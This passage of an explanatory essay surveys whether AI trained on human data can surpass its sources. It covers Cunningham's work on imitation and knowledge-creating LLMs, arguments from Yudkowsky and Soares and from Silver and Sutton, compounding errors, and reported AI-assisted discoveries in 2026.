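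Their experiment also covers only half of Cunningham's mechanism, because the model recognizes good ideas without producing any. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) attempts the other half. One model learns from citations to choose the better of two papers, and a second learns by reinforcement learning to propose ideas that the first scores highly. This is very close to the search Cunningham outlined. The method goes beyond imitation, and a high score would only show that an idea resembles work people cite.

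There is less evidence on priors. The networks that Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained on planetary orbits show that built-in assumptions affect what a model learns, but there were no human forecasters to beat. BrainGPT, a model that Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues trained further on neuroscience papers, is more relevant. According to Gong and colleagues, it predicted the results of experiments better than neuroscientists did. Its predictions were judged against actual laboratory results, so the experts' opinions did not limit how well it could score. But the model was trained on a large body of research, and its success could come just as easily from combining many papers as from better assumptions about the brain.

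*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Models the size of GPT-2 could not discover the concept of zero in simple arithmetic unaided, whether or not they had first trained on ordinary language. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples involving zero, and earlier language training roughly halved the number they needed. Current models are far larger than GPT-2, so the failure may not carry over to them.

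A stronger test would remove a known discovery from the training data and see whether a model could make it. The programmer Simon Willison describes plans by the makers of Talkie, a language model trained on text from before 1931, to test whether such models can come up with inventions made after their training data ends. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model with no text from after 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A success would be hard to attribute to priors alone, since the model might also have combined ideas that different physicists had already published.

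## Does training on human data set a ceiling on what AI can do?

The experiments show that imitators can outscore their sources, but not how far imitators can surpass them. Most of the debate about that has been separate from Cunningham's essay. Cunningham thanked five people for comments, including Rob Donnelly, who first suggested the mechanism of different priors, and Giorgio Martini, who contributed the point about Shakespearean sonnets. Abreu and colleagues later cited the essay in their work on transcendence. Otherwise it seems to have drawn little public discussion, and a web search for its title found no forum thread about it.

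### Predicting the world through people

One argument against a ceiling is that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Its author can produce the entry "10403, 101, 103" by multiplying 101 and 103, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 10403 to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to manage this with large primes.

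Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same idea to science in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that has read only texts from before 1602 and must predict the entries in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never worked out the laws behind its motion. Training would strengthen any part of the network that helped it predict when Mars would appear to move backwards. To keep improving its predictions, the AI would have to learn things that Brahe did not know.

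This is close to Cunningham's astronomy example, and it works because the sky determined what Brahe wrote. If the training text contained only essays about Mars, a model would have to learn more about what astronomers believed, including their mistakes, to predict the text better.

Some predictions do require superhuman ability, but a particular model may not learn it. This reply to Yudkowsky's post applies to both examples. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without finding a general law of gravity. Yudkowsky and Soares grant much of this. They argue only that an AI trained to imitate people can in principle surpass them, and when they drafted the answer in early 2025, they thought LLMs had not quite done so. They later added a note that AI had begun to outperform human mathematicians in some ways.

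They also suggest a simpler route, in which an AI learns the same general skills as people but uses them faster and with fewer mistakes. Their evidence is AlphaGo, a program that learned from many human Go games and went on to beat the best players. But AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself, so its victories do not show how far the human games alone would have taken it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds advantages that do not depend on better judgment. Computers can search through possibilities faster than any person can, and an AI could copy itself. People can also work together, but they can share knowledge only as fast as they can speak or write. A thousand copies of a competent programmer could outproduce any single programmer, even if none of them wrote better code than the original. Cunningham's four standards would not reflect this advantage because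 they measure how accurate answers are, not how many a system can produce.

### Drawing out what a model knows

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues the opposite, that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond the people imitated. It is concerned with models that copy a chosen group of safe people. Cunningham's algebra supports this view for a single source, since a model that learns everything from one consistent person also learns that person's mistakes.

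The paper gives a more hopeful account of models that predict people in general, because a user could ask for the work of someone who doesn't exist yet. For example, a prompt might look like the opening of a paper from a more scientifically advanced future. The output would still be limited to what some conceivable human could write, but that limit is high, since a conceivable mathematician might prove things that no actual mathematician has.

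A model trained on most of the internet has also absorbed more facts and more programming languages than any one person knows, and someone who asks it enough questions can draw that knowledge out. Some prompt or further training could probably get the model to combine what it knows.

But the knowledge might not combine easily. *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?* describes a model that first estimates what kind of person wrote the prompt, then activates that person's likely beliefs and skills and suppresses the rest. Some further training would not easily make such a model superhuman, because it would still use only about one person's share of what it has learned at a time. This is one of several hypotheses in the post; another is that the model learns a single superhuman picture of the world and a general reasoner that uses it.

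The experiment with invented facts suggests something in between. The model already had the facts from both experts, but it combined them much more often when it could write out the intermediate step.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Cunningham concedes that his formal model leaves out a weakness. In the model, an AI answers separate questions, whereas an LLM writes text one piece at a time and has to continue from what it has written. An LLM that has learned only from experts has never seen the situations that experts avoid. Cunningham quotes Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon, who wrote in 2023 that such an LLM does worse the further it gets from an expert's usual states.

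Suppose a model makes a mistake on one step in a thousand. If its mistakes are independent, a 100-step task will contain 0.1 wrong steps on average. If the first mistake causes the model to get every later step wrong, the average is about 4.9. For a 200-step task, the first average doubles to 0.2, but the second nearly quadruples, to about 19. A model could therefore beat people at single questions and still do worse than they do on a long project.

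How much this matters depends on the training data. If the data include people getting into trouble and recovering, an imitator can learn to recover too. Amateur chess players often have to play on from bad positions, which may help explain why two of the chess networks could outperform their sources over whole games. Cundy and Ermon's remedy lets the model backtrack, and they still present it as imitation learning. Reinforcement learning also helps, because the model practices in situations that its own mistakes created, but this goes beyond imitation.

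### Learning on the job

People also get better at a subject while they work on it. A mathematician who spends months in an unfamiliar field acquires new concepts. A standard LLM's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use it. The model can keep notes in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time), but the network that processes them doesn't change. Some critics conclude that imitation captures what people know at a given moment but not how they learn over weeks and months.

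In online discussions of this objection, people often cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose researchers recorded all of its progress from beginner to a grandmaster's rating of 2500, then trained a second network to continue the record. AlphaZero could reach 3500 by playing more games. Critics doubt that the second network could reach 3500 with fixed weights, because the only practical way to learn the result of millions of further learning steps is to carry them out. A network that did so would be using a learning method like AlphaZero's, and its improvement would no longer come from imitation.

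One reply is that an LLM can write down a new idea, read it back and build on it, so it is not limited to what it can work out in one pass through the network. The critics answer with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. They predict that it could not make progress in the subject, because its own notes would make no more sense to it than the textbooks did. Nobody has run this experiment, but it resembles the tests that Talkie's makers have planned for models trained on old text.

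Others attribute the limit to the transformer, which puts each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, rather than to imitation itself. Imitation might be enough to teach a model with a different design how to learn. Developers might also get around the problem by repeatedly retraining a model on its own best work, but then the learning would come from something besides imitation, as the critics say it must. Much useful research may not need any new concepts, in which case a model could go far before reaching this limit.

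The objection does little to weaken the 2023 essay, which is about answers to separate questions. It matters more to the question of whether an imitator could do the work of a scientist who has to develop a new field.

### Human judgment and real consequences

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the limit depends on where a model's feedback comes from. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they think it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics, because new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people already understand. Silver made a similar argument at a talk in Heidelberg, saying that human knowledge doesn't explain how AI can learn to solve problems for itself, as reported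 by Physics World.

Silver and Sutton also criticize training on human ratings. If an expert judges a proposed experiment before anyone has run it, the AI learns what the expert expects to work, and it can't discover a strategy that the expert would undervalue. They call the usual result "an impenetrable ceiling". They want rewards that come from consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or the measured strength of a new material. People can still provide this feedback, for example by rating a cake after eating it instead of guessing from the recipe how it will taste.

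Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs, which let it explore mathematics that the human examples did not cover.

Silver and Sutton also imagine an AI that learned from the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that an AI without access to the world would be stuck with the ideas of its time.

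This only appears to contradict the example of Brahe's journal, because the imaginary AI in that example learns from measurements, while the other learns from explanations and accepted answers. Real training data contain both, so a ceiling on learning from human opinion need not apply to everything people have written down. Silver and Sutton also go too far when they say that existing data cannot capture new insights. Two known facts can imply a third that nobody has noticed, as the experiment with invented facts showed on a small scale.

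### Sharing knowledge and creating it

By February 2026, Cunningham had moved closer to Silver and Sutton's view. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, he writes that LLMs have traditionally learned from human judgment, through labels from paid raters or customers, and so rarely go beyond human expertise. He calls these knowledge-sharing LLMs. Knowledge-creating LLMs train against the real world, for example by reinforcement learning with an automatic check on whether an answer is right, and can discover things nobody knew. He regards the two as ends of a continuum and places the shift toward the second in the previous 18 months.

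He illustrates the difference with a diagram of what various tasks cost three people, each of whom has a specialty. The knowledge-sharing model matches the lowest cost on every task. The knowledge-creating model pushes below it on some of them. With made-up numbers for the hours each task takes, the diagram might look like this:

| Task | Doctor | Lawyer | Programmer | Knowledge-sharing model | Knowledge-creating model |
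|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose an illness | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Draft a contract | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed up a program | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |

When Cunningham says that knowledge-sharing models are rarely superhuman, he is mostly applying a stricter standard than before, not retracting his 2023 title. If we apply the earlier standards to hours instead of errors, the knowledge-sharing model easily beats both the average person and the best person overall. It also meets the super-strong standard, because his formula only requires it to do no worse than the best person on each task. It does not meet his working definition of superhuman, which is answering some question better than any human can. The diagram is idealized, since a real model does not always match the right expert.

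Still, Cunningham's emphasis has changed. In 2023 he presented interpolation, better priors and tacit knowledge as ways for an imitator to beat everyone on a question. None of them appears in the diagram, and he now mentions research on transcendence, including work by Abreu and colleagues, as an exception. He also classes training on ratings as knowledge sharing, although he had earlier described it as a way to turn tacit knowledge into better work than people can produce. But his division doesn't exactly match the one between human and nonhuman feedback, because he lists films among the things a knowledge-creating model might make, given a good enough automatic measure of human preferences.

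Training against the real world may not remove the need for new data, either. Cunningham thinks whether it does depends on how many independent factors a problem has. In the earlier farming example, three observations were enough to work out three weights and predict the profit from a field nobody had seen. If profit depended on 20 unrelated weights, the same three observations would leave most of them unknown, however much computation a model used. He notes that many domains that looked complicated have turned out to have a simple structure.

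The two kinds of model also differ in their economic effects. Cunningham expects people to use knowledge-sharing models mostly outside their own expertise and early in their careers, and the models to reduce what experts can charge for their knowledge. Asking such a model the same question again adds little, whereas it can be worth using billions of tokens (pieces of text) on one problem with a knowledge-creating model. The developer of a knowledge-creating model also has a reason to keep the answer exclusive.

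He illustrates this with a small model. Suppose 101 people each have one unit of labor, the best production method makes 2 goods per unit, and the second-best makes 1. The person with the best method hires the other 100, pays each 1 good, and makes a profit of 100 out of total output of 202. Sharing the method with everybody leaves output at 202 but eliminates the profit. If the owner instead improves the method to make 3 goods per unit while rivals stay at 1, output rises to 303 and the profit to 200.

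### Discoveries in 2026

If training against the real world lets models create knowledge, the pace of discovery should pick up. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in *Notes* on 14 August 2026, METR's Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such a change in public records. They found that discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. They could attribute 18 of those 39 to AI with some confidence. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

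They thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more progress. AI had also helped to solve three problems from well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to it in three or more dimensions.

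Seven measures of optimization, such as the time needed to train a small language model, showed no clear acceleration. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because LLMs had set several records on such problems. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, had already described a pattern that might explain it, in which AI agents work like robots that pick the low-hanging apples. According to a forum version, *An Apple-Picking Model for AI R&D*, agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about a month of professional effort before they stopped making progress. Adding more agents helped less than adding more people would. Labs may also have kept some discoveries secret.

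Some discoveries seem to have needed little direction from experts. In the METR note, Cunningham and Rush quote Anthropic's account of its result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving algorithms, could work on large classes of problems at once without extensive expert supervision of each one.

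Discoveries such as the Jacobian counterexample show that systems that start from human data can go beyond what humans knew, but they don't show that imitation is enough. Cunningham and Rush recall that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in April 2025 why models that had memorized so much had not made a single discovery. They suggest that models may have since begun making discoveries partly because of the shift to training against the real world. The timing fits, but models and budgets also grew over that period. People contributed too, and Cunningham and Rush warn that even a discovery made with a generic prompt can depend on expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. To isolate the role of imitation, researchers would have to give the same problems and the same amount of computing to a version of the model that had learned only from human text.
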